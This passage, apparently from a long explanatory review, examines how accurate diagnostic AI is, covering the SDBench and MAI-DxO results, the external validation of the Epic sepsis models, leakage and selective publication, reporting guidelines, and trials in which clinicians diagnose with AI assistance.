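King's team built a harder test around this problem. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, published by Nori, Daswani and colleagues in *Science* in October 2026, introduces SDBench, a benchmark in which the system has to work up each case itself. The system, called the diagnostic agent, starts with a short case summary that doesn't give the diagnosis away. At each turn, it asks a question, orders a test or commits to a diagnosis. A gatekeeper with access to the full case supplies only the information the agent asks for. When the agent commits, a judge scores its diagnosis against the true one from 1 to 5, and a score of 4 or 5 counts as correct. The benchmark also adds up the estimated cost of the tests, so an agent can't look good simply by ordering everything.

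Sometimes the agent orders a test that the real patient never had. The gatekeeper then makes up a realistic result, because a refusal could reveal that the test was irrelevant. The invented result may be more helpful or more misleading than a real one would have been, and this can't be checked because there is no real result to compare it with.

Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) directs a language model to act as a panel of clinicians with different approaches, who propose diagnoses, choose the next question or test, and revise their views as results come in. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives the main results for 304 complex cases from The New England Journal of Medicine and for a separate set of more typical emergency department cases.

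| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Complex, physicians without references | 83% | 22% |
| Complex, physicians with textbooks and the internet | 83% | 36% |
| Emergency department | 80% | 47% |

The two rows for complex cases address a criticism of an earlier version of the study. When Microsoft announced MAI-DxO in June 2025, it reported 85.5% accuracy for the system and 20% for 21 physicians. The physicians were American and British generalists who were not allowed to use search engines, textbooks, colleagues or AI, according to The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far*. Carvalho, Madden and Paramsothy (2025) objected in *AI vs doctors* that such resources define modern medical practice, and that 21 generalists were too few for broad conclusions.

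Physicians solved 36% of the complex cases when they could use textbooks and the internet, compared with 22% when they could not. This narrowed the gap to MAI-DxO from 61 percentage points to 47, so the lack of references explains less than a quarter of the original gap.

The choice of physicians may explain more of MAI-DxO's advantage. Microsoft compared the system with individual general physicians and, according to EconoTimes, did not include specialist teams. A generalist would normally refer such a puzzling patient to a specialist, who might recognise the disease at once. The study therefore shows that MAI-DxO diagnoses rare and confusing diseases much better than a general physician working alone, but not how it compares with a hospital that brings in the right specialists.

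Another concern is that language models may have been trained on the journal's published cases. This is less likely for the emergency cases, which come from hospital records that researchers can obtain only after completing training and signing a data agreement. MAI-DxO still solved 80% of them. These cases are also more ordinary, and the physicians did better on them. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that results depend heavily on the underlying language model and that MAI-DxO's gains were limited in emergencies. "Gains" here presumably means what the panel method adds to a model working alone, since MAI-DxO still led physicians by 33 points on the emergency cases.

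Microsoft also reports that a cheaper version of the system solved 81% of the complex cases at less than half the estimated cost of the systems it was compared with. The costs are based on estimated prices for simulated tests, and no hospital has yet achieved these savings.

### Real patients' records

Two studies from April 2026 used the records of real patients, which are messier than published cases. In one, researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston gave an OpenAI model the electronic records of emergency patients as they stood at three points between arrival and hospital admission, so the model had only the information that the treating physicians had at the time. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports that the model outperformed two experienced physicians overall.

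Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that an AI model made correct or nearly correct diagnoses in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians. The comparison covered 76 emergency patients, according to M3 Global Research. The result is promising but imprecise, because the 12-point difference represents only about nine patients.

The researchers point out that the model worked from text alone, while physicians also look at and listen to their patients. One of them, Adam Rodman, doubts that it would have done as well with the records of a patient who had spent a month in hospital. David Reich, a physician at Mount Sinai in New York who was not involved in the research, told the same reporters that the model may be ready for use, but that nobody knows how to introduce it so that it improves care.

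The other study was larger and took place in a hospital with fewer resources. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) tested ten leading models on inpatients of a large public hospital in Johannesburg. The models received clinical notes, vital signs, laboratory results, scans and radiologists' reports. For each of 300 cases, a pair of senior specialists reviewed the full record and agreed on a diagnosis. The researchers used this as the reference standard for both the models' diagnoses and those the ward doctors had recorded during care.

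All ten models scored significantly higher than the ward doctors. GPT-5.1 scored highest, and the ward doctors outperformed it in at most 18% of cases. Price made little difference to the scores. GPT-5 Mini cost about two US cents per case and scored within 5% of GPT-5.1. On the researchers' safety scale, the models made dangerous suggestions no more often than the ward doctors did, but Bassett and colleagues still consider such suggestions a concern.

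The scores come from three of the ten AI models under test, which rated each diagnosis from 1 to 5 on its closeness to the specialists' answer and on related qualities. They can't be compared with the 52.1% reported by Takita and colleagues, which is a percentage of correct diagnoses. The three models were not told whose answer they were rating, and none favoured its own. They could still all have favoured the full, orderly answers that language models write over the brief notes written on a busy ward.

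Like the jury, however, human judges in the study tended to favour the models. Bassett and colleagues chose 161 of the 300 cases because the models disagreed most with the ward doctors. On these cases, the specialists made their own diagnosis before seeing the models' or the ward's, and they sided with the models more often than with the ward. On the other 139 cases, a mostly random sample, GPT-5.1 also came first and the ward last.

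The specialists may sometimes have been wrong. Bassett and colleagues had the two most senior panels review 20 cases in which the models and the specialists disagreed most, showing them both answers. The researchers interpret the outcome as evidence that the models together had outperformed the original specialists. Twenty hand-picked cases can't establish that in general, but they show that a model can lose points for a correct diagnosis when the reference standard is wrong, a problem that will grow as models improve.

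The researchers left out simple cases and those in which an essential test was missing, such as a suspected stroke without a brain scan, so neither the ward doctors nor the models faced ordinary, unselected patients. In every case, a doctor had already ordered the tests that the suspected disease called for. The models also scored about 6% higher when they received the radiologists' reports along with the scans, so part of their success depended on the work of human experts. MAI-DxO had to choose its own tests, but it did so only in written cases.

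How often a model answers also matters to a hospital. The two Claude models, made by Anthropic, returned a diagnosis for only about 65% of cases, mainly because they accepted no more than 100 images at a time and some patients had several hundred. The average scores exclude the unanswered cases, which a hospital would have had to diagnose another way.

### How quickly the evidence ages

The meta-analysis by Takita and colleagues includes none of these newer models because researchers need months to test a model, write up the results and get them through peer review.

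| Publication | System | System released or announced | Results published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takita and colleagues | GPT-4 (most tested) | March 2023 | March 2025 | 24 months |
| Harvard and Beth Israel study | o1-preview | September 2024 | April 2026 | 19 months |
| Science paper on MAI-DxO | MAI-DxO | June 2025 | October 2026 | 16 months |
| Bassett and colleagues | GPT-5.1 (best-scoring) | November 2025 | April 2026 | 5 months |

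Bassett and colleagues were fastest partly because they released their paper without waiting for a journal. A meta-analysis that included it would add another delay, since Takita and colleagues took nine months to publish after their search ended. Meanwhile, new studies keep appearing. More than 60 later papers already cite *Comparing Diagnostic Accuracy of Clinical Professionals and Large Language Models* (2025), another meta-analysis of the same question. One of those papers tested several models on 39,375 patients from a university emergency department, though on triage (sorting patients by urgency) rather than diagnosis.

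Accuracy figures go out of date fastest. Progress can be measured by testing old and new models on the same cases. In the Harvard and Beth Israel study, the newer model often outperformed GPT-4, just as newer models improved on the radiology exam described earlier. Subtracting 52.1% from MAI-DxO's 83% would not measure progress, because the cases and the scoring differ. The finding that AI trails expert physicians by 15.8 points describes the models of 2023 and early 2024, so it is not a sound basis for judging a model that a hospital could use today.

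Findings about how researchers test models stay relevant longer than findings about a particular model's accuracy. Twenty cases are too few to test any model, and a physician without references will still do worse than one who can look things up.

Bassett and colleagues found that different models tended to do well and badly on the same cases, especially when they came from the same company, and suggest overlapping training data as one possible cause. If so, a doctor who asks a second model to check the first does not get a fully independent opinion, and this would remain true of newer models trained on much the same material.

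Researchers can shorten the delay by publishing the test. Nori and colleagues have released the code for their benchmark, so anyone with access to the cases can test a new model soon after its release. Comparing that model with specialists would still require recruiting them. Evidence from live patients takes even longer. Microsoft and Beth Israel plan a study in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO while physicians assess them independently, but EconoTimes reports that Microsoft has not given a start date.

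## Why do accuracy figures differ so much between studies and hospitals?

Two hospitals can report different accuracy for the same AI system because it works better in one of them or because their researchers measured it differently, and published figures often reflect both. A hospital may need to adjust the system or do without it if the difference in performance is real, but if only the measurements differ, researchers need to do a better study.

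### Moving a system to a new hospital

Developers usually first test a system on patients from the hospitals that supplied its training data, which is called internal validation. External validation uses patients from other hospitals, so it comes closer to showing how the system will perform at a hospital that buys it. Xu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of liver cancer imaging by Salehi and colleagues, who pooled internal and external validation results separately.

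| | Internal validation | External validation |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 84% (81–87%) | 85% (78–89%) |
| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 92% (90–94%) | 84% (72–91%) |
| False alarms per 1,000 people without liver cancer | 80 | 160 |

A drop in specificity from 92% to 84% doubles the false alarms. Sensitivity hardly changed, so a hospital that looked only for missed cancers would not notice the increase. The size of the increase is uncertain, since the external interval allows for anything from 90 to 280 false alarms per 1,000 people. The two averages may also come from different systems, so the gap between them doesn't show what happens to a particular system when it moves to a new site.

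*Development and validation of artificial intelligence to detect and diagnose liver lesions* (2021) tested a system that finds lesions in ultrasound images and then names their type. It detected 87.0% of lesions in the internal test, but only 80.3% and 73.9% in two outside groups. It named the type of the lesions it found about equally well in both settings, with a sensitivity of 84% internally and 85% externally. Overall, it found and correctly named roughly 73% of lesions in the internal test and 64% in the external ones. Specificity was 97% in both, so that figure alone would not have shown the decline.

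Systems lose accuracy in a new hospital for several reasons. The patients may be sicker, or more of them may have conditions that resemble the disease. A scanner from another manufacturer may produce images with different contrast and noise from those in the training data. If the disease is rarer, a larger share of positive results will be false. A model that depends on a blood test will do badly where staff order that test late or not at all. One widely used sepsis model has had most of these problems.

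### The Epic Sepsis Model

In 2018, Epic Systems, an American electronic health record software company, released a model that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes from the data in the record. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (University of Michigan, 2021) tested a sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of them with sepsis. The model's AUC was 0.63. At the alert threshold examined, it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. It still raised alerts in 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. Clinicians had already treated many of the patients it correctly flagged. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, or one for every 38 stays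 with an alert.

Much of the gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's may come from how each side defined sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset of sepsis from when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of US health agencies and removed scores produced after a clinician acted. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on an imprecise definition that meant little to hospitals or patients. His team's measurement is more useful because an alert that arrives after the doctor has recognised sepsis is too late to help.

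Later studies also found real differences between hospitals. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled 11 results for the model and found an average AUC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). Nine of the 11 came from a single study of nine hospitals in one network, where the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, so differences between research teams can't explain that range. The model did worst in the two hospitals where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of patients, and best in two where it affected 4% to 5%. By the formula given earlier, the 11 results imply a prediction interval from about 0.50 to 0.80, so in a new hospital the model's ranking of patients could be anywhere from no better than chance to fairly useful.

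External results are sometimes close to the developer's. Patel and colleagues also pooled tests of Epic's deterioration index, which predicts death or an unplanned move to intensive care, and found an AUC of 0.79, compared with Epic's own figure of 0.80.

### A better model with the same local problem

Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, with a different type of algorithm that hospitals can retrain on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still used the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) was the first large external test of the new version, led by Andrew Wong, who had also led the 2021 study. It covered 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, each of which had retrained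 the model. To compare the sites, the researchers found the cutoff score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

| Health system | Patients with sepsis | AUC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
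| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, whose AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. But a hospital can't copy another's threshold. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases, and if MetroHealth had used Michigan's 14, it would have had more false alarms. The new version had a higher AUC at MetroHealth than at Oregon, but a larger share of its alerts at MetroHealth were false because sepsis was less than a third as common there.

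Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis that patients already have when they arrive than sepsis that develops in hospital. At Emory and MetroHealth, at least 60% of sepsis cases began in the emergency department, compared with 39% at Michigan and 44% at Oregon. Patients at Michigan and Oregon also had longer and more complicated stays.

The timing of blood counts also affected the figures. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores during a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available. The researchers therefore excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis within that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they are counted as missed, a threshold that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches about 42% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. Some of that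 difference reflects how quickly each hospital draws and processes blood, which changing the algorithm would not fix.

### Emergency triage: why an AUC does not settle the threshold

AI models can help in emergency triage by estimating which patients will become critically ill. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage and pooled four that covered adults. The pooled AUC for predicting critical care or deterioration was 0.874 (95% confidence interval 0.845 to 0.898). The 95% prediction interval was wider, from 0.803 to 0.922, and is itself a rough estimate because it is based on only four studies.

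These are good results, but an emergency department still has to decide how high a score should move someone to the front of the queue. As an illustration, suppose that 200 of 10,000 arrivals are critically ill, and that the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width. A model with an AUC of 0.874 could then work in either of these ways:

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
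| Critically ill patients found | 180 | 120 |
| Critically ill patients missed | 20 | 80 |
| False alarms | about 3,600 | about 840 |

The AUC is the same in both columns, so the department has to choose by weighing missed patients against false alarms.

Under the same assumptions, a department that insisted on finding 90% of critically ill patients would have about 5,200 false alarms if its AUC were 0.803, and about 2,300 if it were 0.922. Both AUCs fall within the prediction interval, so either result would fit the published evidence.

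In four studies that allowed a direct comparison, the AI models had AUCs 0.065 to 0.120 higher than conventional triage. Ashour and El-Banna could not pool these differences because the studies did not report the statistics needed to compare two methods on the same patients. Using assumed thresholds and illness rates, they estimated that AI triage might miss 12 to 38 fewer critical cases per 10,000 visits and raise 45 to 120 more false alarms. Three or four extra false alarms for each additional critical patient identified would be a good trade-off in most departments, but nobody has yet observed it. They conclude that AUCs alone do not show that AI triage is better at the thresholds clinicians would use, or that it is ready for routine use.

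### Which patients count, and when

A model's accuracy also depends on which patients researchers include. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested the second Epic model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham hospitals. The AUC was 0.85 under one standard definition of sepsis, but 0.69 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

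The overall figure was higher because 68% of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home. Only six of those 135,163 visits involved sepsis. So the model mostly had to rank septic patients above people who were well enough to leave. A model can rank a septic patient above someone with a sprained ankle and still be little help to a doctor on a ward full of feverish, elderly people. Both figures are correct, but a hospital that wants alerts for its inpatients should use the lower one.

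Preselection can also make the task harder than it is in practice. Most of the melanoma studies described earlier included only lesions that were pigmented or already looked suspicious, so they provide little evidence of accuracy on ordinary skin.

Researchers must also decide what counts as one test when a model produces a new score every 15 minutes. In the four-site study, Wong and colleagues first treated each hospital encounter as a single test, which was positive if any score before the onset of sepsis crossed the threshold. Between 13% and 26% of these positive results were correct. When they instead counted each high score as correct only if sepsis followed within four hours, the figure was 2% to 4%. This second figure is more useful to a nurse deciding whether to go to the bedside now, while the first is more useful for deciding whom to put on a watch list.

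### What counts as the disease

Dutta and colleagues also show how much depends on the reference standard. They compared the same scores with three official definitions of sepsis.

| Definition | Main use | Cases found | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 2,366 | 0.94 |

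The model and the patients are the same in every row. A developer could truthfully advertise an AUC of 0.94 and a critic could just as truthfully report 0.85, a gap as large as many that researchers attribute to better algorithms.

None of these definitions is as definitive as a biopsy. Sepsis-3, as Wong and colleagues applied it, requires a doctor to have ordered both a culture and antibiotics, so a patient whose sepsis nobody recognised counts as not having it. If the model also missed that patient, the miss is counted as a correct negative. The alerts may also influence the diagnosis, because a doctor who sees one may order a culture and antibiotics, which can make a false alarm look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this risk, since clinicians in their study saw the alerts, but sepsis rates did not rise after the new model was introduced, which makes a large effect less likely.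 Dutta and colleagues avoided the problem by hiding the scores from clinicians.

### Leakage and selective publication

A fair test uses patients whose data played no part in training the model. Leakage occurs when information from the test set, or about the answer itself, gets into the model. Suppose a researcher has four scans from each patient and sets aside a random fifth of the scans for testing. More than 99% of the test scans will then belong to a patient who also has a scan in the training data. The model may recognise that patient's anatomy instead of the disease, and its score will then be too high. To avoid this, researchers should divide the data by patient rather than by scan, but readers often can't check whether they did. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Pediatric Lung Sound Analysis*, a review of systems that listen to children's breathing, found that many studies did not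 specify a separate test set.

A model's inputs can also reflect the diagnosis it is supposed to predict. The original Epic model used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis, although doctors often order antibiotics because they suspect it. The newer model may still depend partly on doctors' suspicions. Doctors use a blood test for lactate when they suspect sepsis. When Dutta and colleagues used only scores from before the first lactate order, the AUC under Sepsis-3 fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It did not fall when they used only scores from before the first blood culture or intravenous antibiotic.

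Even perfectly conducted studies can mislead if researchers publish only favorable results. If 100 teams each tested a system with a true sensitivity of 80% on 50 patients with the disease, about 19 teams would find at least 43 of the 50 cases by chance. If only those teams published, a meta-analysis would report a sensitivity of about 88%, and readers could not find the error by examining individual papers. Takita and colleagues found signs of missing studies in the research on language models.

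A similar choice arises within studies, because researchers often test several versions of a system. *Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image-Based Hepatocellular Carcinoma Diagnosis* (2023), another meta-analysis of liver cancer imaging, reports an average sensitivity of 89% and specificity of 90% across all results, but 93% and 95% when only the best results are used. Choosing the best results halved the apparent rate of false alarms, from 10% to 5%, without improving any system.

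### Shortcuts and the COVID-19 models

Researchers built diagnostic models quickly in response to COVID-19, and many of the models repeated these errors. *Prediction models for diagnosis and prognosis of covid-19* (Wynants, Van Calster and colleagues, 2020) reviewed the first 31 models and rated all the studies at high risk of bias. Common reasons were unrepresentative comparison patients and overfitting, in which a model fits the quirks of its training data so closely that it fails on new patients.

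Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2021), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate for COVID-19*, examined 62 papers on chest X-rays and CT scans and judged none of the models fit for clinical use. Some developers had taken their COVID-19 images from adults and their comparison images from a collection of X-rays of young children. A model could do well on such data just by distinguishing adults from children. Age is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right answer in the researchers' data but has no reliable connection with the disease. Testing on more images from the same collections would not expose the shortcut, because it works there too, but testing on adults with and without COVID-19 from a new hospital probably would.

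Later reviews describe the same pattern. Caliman-Sturdza (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for COVID-19 Diagnosis*, writes that early studies found high accuracy in internal tests, but that most were biased, had little external validation and applied poorly to real patients. The pandemic was an extreme case because developers had little data and had to work quickly, so these findings are weaker evidence about models that developers had years to build and test.

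### Do researchers report what readers need?

Researchers now have several guidelines on what to disclose. STARD-AI, published in 2025, covers studies that compare an AI system's results with a reference standard, while TRIPOD+AI covers studies that develop or test a prediction model. The checklist in *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) includes the reasons for the sample size, whether the people who determined the outcome were blinded, and how performance varied. It isn't always obvious which guideline applies, but *Developing a reporting guideline for artificial intelligence-centred diagnostic test accuracy studies*, the 2021 protocol for STARD-AI, suggests TRIPOD's AI version for models that give each person a probability of developing a condition.

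Reviewers use PROBAST+AI to judge whether a study's methods were sound, whereas reporting guidelines cover only whether the researchers described them. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* explains that reviewers check, among other things, whether each predictor would be available when a clinician uses the model and whether the researchers guarded against leakage. These checks address the main weaknesses in the original tests of the Epic model.

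Compliance with reporting checklists varies widely. *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality* (2026) examined 53 studies. Those using machine learning reported an average of 28% of the items in TRIPOD+AI, while those using conventional statistics reported 38% of the items in the older TRIPOD checklist. The checklists differ, so the gap may not mean that machine learning researchers were less careful. Average compliance was 60% in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning in Sexual Health and Dysfunction*, a review of cancer research, and 79% in *A systematic review of artificial intelligence in radiotherapy associated cardiovascular toxicity*.

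A high average reporting score can hide serious omissions, because a clear title counts as much as a justified sample size. In the radiotherapy review, nearly all the studies met the requirements for titles, abstracts and objectives, but only 23% justified their sample size and 16% reported a blinded assessment of the outcome. *Artificial Intelligence in Arthroplasty* describes a check of joint replacement abstracts against four TRIPOD+AI criteria. None met all four, and fewer than one in five gave confidence intervals.

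Researchers also tend to report the measures on which models look best. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* covers 75 studies of patients with sepsis. The reviewers found an AUC or its equivalent in 64 of them, but found calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risk, in only 38. Three studies evaluated a model prospectively.

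Poor reporting also limits how well reviewers can assess studies. *Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, used the original PROBAST instead of PROBAST+AI, partly because many of the studies reported too little about leakage, calibration and thresholds. The reviewers expected a full assessment to mostly measure missing information rather than demonstrated bias. A poor rating for such a study therefore doesn't prove that its model is bad, but a hospital still has no grounds for trusting the model.

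### When the review is the problem

Reviewers can add errors of their own. *Artificial intelligence support for diagnosis of neurodevelopmental disorders during childhood* (Alberca-González and Fernández-Jiménez, 2026) assessed 64 reviews of AI for conditions such as autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, which reported accuracy figures of up to 99%. It rated 80% of the reviews as critically low in quality, meaning each had more than one critical flaw, and only 5% as high.

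One common problem is a pooled average that doesn't match the results of any one study or hospital. Xu and colleagues highlight a meta-analysis of brain and other nervous system tumours with a pooled sensitivity of 94% and a confidence interval from 91% to 95%. The I-squared was 97.6%, which means that nearly all the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance. A hospital would therefore be far too confident if it used this narrow interval to predict its own results. Ashour and El-Banna were more cautious with studies that predicted hospital admission. They listed the AUCs, which ranged from 0.80 to 0.93, without averaging them because the studies differed too much.

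Umbrella reviews can compound the problem by averaging results that are already averages. Jodalli and colleagues combined the pooled results of six reviews of oral cancer and got a sensitivity of 90%, with a confidence interval from 81% to 99%. They found a moderate overlap of 9% between the primary studies in all 15 reviews they collected, although they had to estimate it where a review did not list all its studies. Their statistical method allows for the overlap when calculating the confidence interval, but repeated studies still carry extra weight in the average.

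The review also uses the confidence interval to show how much results may vary in future reviews, but a prediction interval is the right measure for that. It reports excluding 37 articles after full-text reading, but the exclusions it lists by reason add up to 40.

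## Do clinicians diagnose better with AI, and do they catch its mistakes?

Most of the accuracy figures so far describe AI working alone, but hospitals usually give its output to a clinician who makes the decision. In studies, clinicians usually diagnose more accurately with AI than without it. But they also reject much of its correct advice and accept some of its wrong advice, so in several trials they scored lower than the AI alone.

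### Reading the same scans with and without AI

Radiology researchers often use a multi-reader multi-case design, in which several radiologists each read the same set of scans with and without AI. Both conditions use the same scans and readers, so easier scans or a better radiologist can't explain a difference in the results. Researchers need several readers because a system that helps one radiologist may not help another.

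A radiologist who remembers a scan may do better the second time even without help from AI. To prevent this, researchers usually leave a washout period of several weeks between the two readings. They can also have half the radiologists start with AI and half without it, so that practice improves the results with and without AI equally.

In *Diagnostic accuracy of artificial intelligence-assisted radiology assessment of cancer*, Zhao, Packer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 34 studies of this kind and pooled 23.

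| | Radiologists without AI | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 67% (58–74%) | 79% (71–88%) |
| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 82% (75–88%) | 87% (82–91%) |

In a set of 1,000 scans, 100 of them showing cancer, the radiologists would find 67 cancers and raise 162 false alarms without AI. With AI, they would find 79 cancers and raise 117 false alarms. Just being more or less willing to flag a scan would not reduce both missed cancers and false alarms, so the result suggests that the AI helped them tell cancer from harmless findings.

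The size of the benefit is less certain. Zhao and colleagues had concerns about bias in half of the 34 studies. In four studies, radiologists saw the AI's output immediately after giving their own answer and could then revise it, so the measured gain includes any improvement from a second look alone. Another four did not report any precaution against readers remembering scans they had already seen. The typical study had only five or six readers, and some used sets of scans very unlike those seen in routine practice. In one study of chest X-rays, 118 of the 169 images showed a nodule, so radiologists had good reason to search every image for one.

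AI also helps doctors find broken bones. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted versus independent physician interpretation for bone fractures*, pooled 17 studies and found that sensitivity rose from 73% without AI to 87% with it, while specificity was 94% without AI and 95% with it. At these rates, doctors using AI would miss 13 of every 100 fractures instead of 27, without sending more healthy people for further tests.

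Junior doctors gained most, with sensitivity rising by 21 percentage points (95% confidence interval 14 to 28), compared with 10 points for senior doctors (−2 to 23). The interval for senior doctors is wide enough to include both no benefit and a benefit as large as the juniors'. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation*, a 2026 study of stroke care, found a similar pattern with language models. Non-specialists' share of correct treatment decisions rose from 60.0% to 84.6%, while senior and specialist physicians improved less.

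Zhang and colleagues, among the first reviewers of diagnostic AI to use *Quadas-3*, judged 17 of their 28 studies to be at high risk of bias in the choice of patients, mainly because researchers had assembled artificial test sets, for instance with equal numbers of broken and unbroken bones. Many studies also relied on experts looking at the same X-rays used in the test to decide which bones were broken, so a fracture that did not show on an X-ray would count as a healthy bone.

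The result for BoneView, a commercial product that appeared in five of the 28 studies, may be the best guide for a hospital. BoneView raised sensitivity by 10 points (9 to 12), with little variation between studies. Systems that researchers built themselves raised it by 14 points, but their results varied much more.

### Physicians with language models

There is much less evidence on physicians who use language models. *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine* (Chen, Alyakin and colleagues, 2026) found 4,609 studies of these models published between January 2022 and September 2025. Only 19 of those that used real-world data were randomised trials, according to *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2026).

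*Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found ten studies that compared clinicians with and without a language model, but could pool diagnostic accuracy from only two. Clinicians with AI were right 1.59 times as often as clinicians without it, with a confidence interval from 0.08 to 32.74. AI could therefore have cut the number of correct diagnoses by 92% or multiplied it by almost 33. The interval is so wide mainly because the t multiplier used to calculate it is 12.7 with two studies, compared with about 2 with many studies.

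In two other studies, combined scores for diagnosis and treatment were 4.9 percentage points higher with AI (0.7 to 9.1). The prediction interval for a new study ran from −32 to 41 points. A hospital therefore can't use the review to predict whether its own doctors would improve, and the individual trials are more informative.

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomly gave 25 of 50 US physicians access to GPT-4 (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). All 50 could also use their usual resources, such as medical reference sites and search engines. They had an hour to work through up to six cases. Graders who did not know which physicians had used GPT-4 scored both their reasoning and their final diagnoses. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference of 2 percentage points (−4 to 8), while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

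Access to GPT-4 hardly helped the physicians, although it could give better answers than their own. Goh and colleagues suggest that the way physicians worded their questions may be one reason. The researchers had refined their own instructions to GPT-4 over several rounds, while nine of the 25 physicians with access had used it at most once before. If so, the trial measures the effect of giving doctors an unfamiliar chatbot more than the value of its advice. A similar trial with 92 physicians, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested GPT-4 on decisions about what to do next for a patient. GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, but each case took about two minutes longer.

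Some of the same researchers then tried to improve how physicians work with GPT-4. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) used the same cases and scoring with 70 physicians. The physician and the AI each assessed the case, then the AI compared the two assessments, pointed out disagreements and criticised each proposed diagnosis. Physicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when they went first, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The model was a version of GPT-4 and scored no higher alone than in the earlier trial, so the improvement probably came from how physicians used it.

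However, the 75% came from the first answers of the physicians who saw the AI's opinion second, not from a separate group, so their gain of 7 points may include some benefit from thinking again. The AI also made some answers worse. Those physicians' scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

Bentegeac and colleagues ran a trial in which 97 physicians, mostly kidney specialists, diagnosed difficult cases that included images. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis among their top three in 37.2% of cases without AI and 57.5% with suggestions from GPT-5. This comparison favors AI more than the one by Goh and colleagues, because physicians without AI had no other resources.

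Physicians in the AI group also gave an answer before they saw each suggestion, and only 25.4% of these first answers were correct, compared with 37.2% of answers in the other group. This may be because physicians try less hard when they know help is coming. The 20-point difference between the groups is therefore a fairer estimate of the benefit than the 32-point rise within the AI group.

| Trial | Physicians without AI | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
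|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82% and 85% | 87% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

The rows use different measures, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. AI alone scored highest in each trial, although Everett and colleagues found no significant difference between AI alone and physicians with AI.

### When does a pair beat its better member?

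The same thing happens outside medicine. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together, on tasks ranging from medical diagnosis to spotting fake hotel reviews. It measured differences in standard deviations to combine results from different tasks.

| Comparison | Average difference (standard deviations) |
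|---|---|
| Pair compared with the human alone | +0.64 |
| Pair compared with the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Same, where the human was better than the AI | +0.46 |
| Same, where the AI was better than the human | −0.54 |

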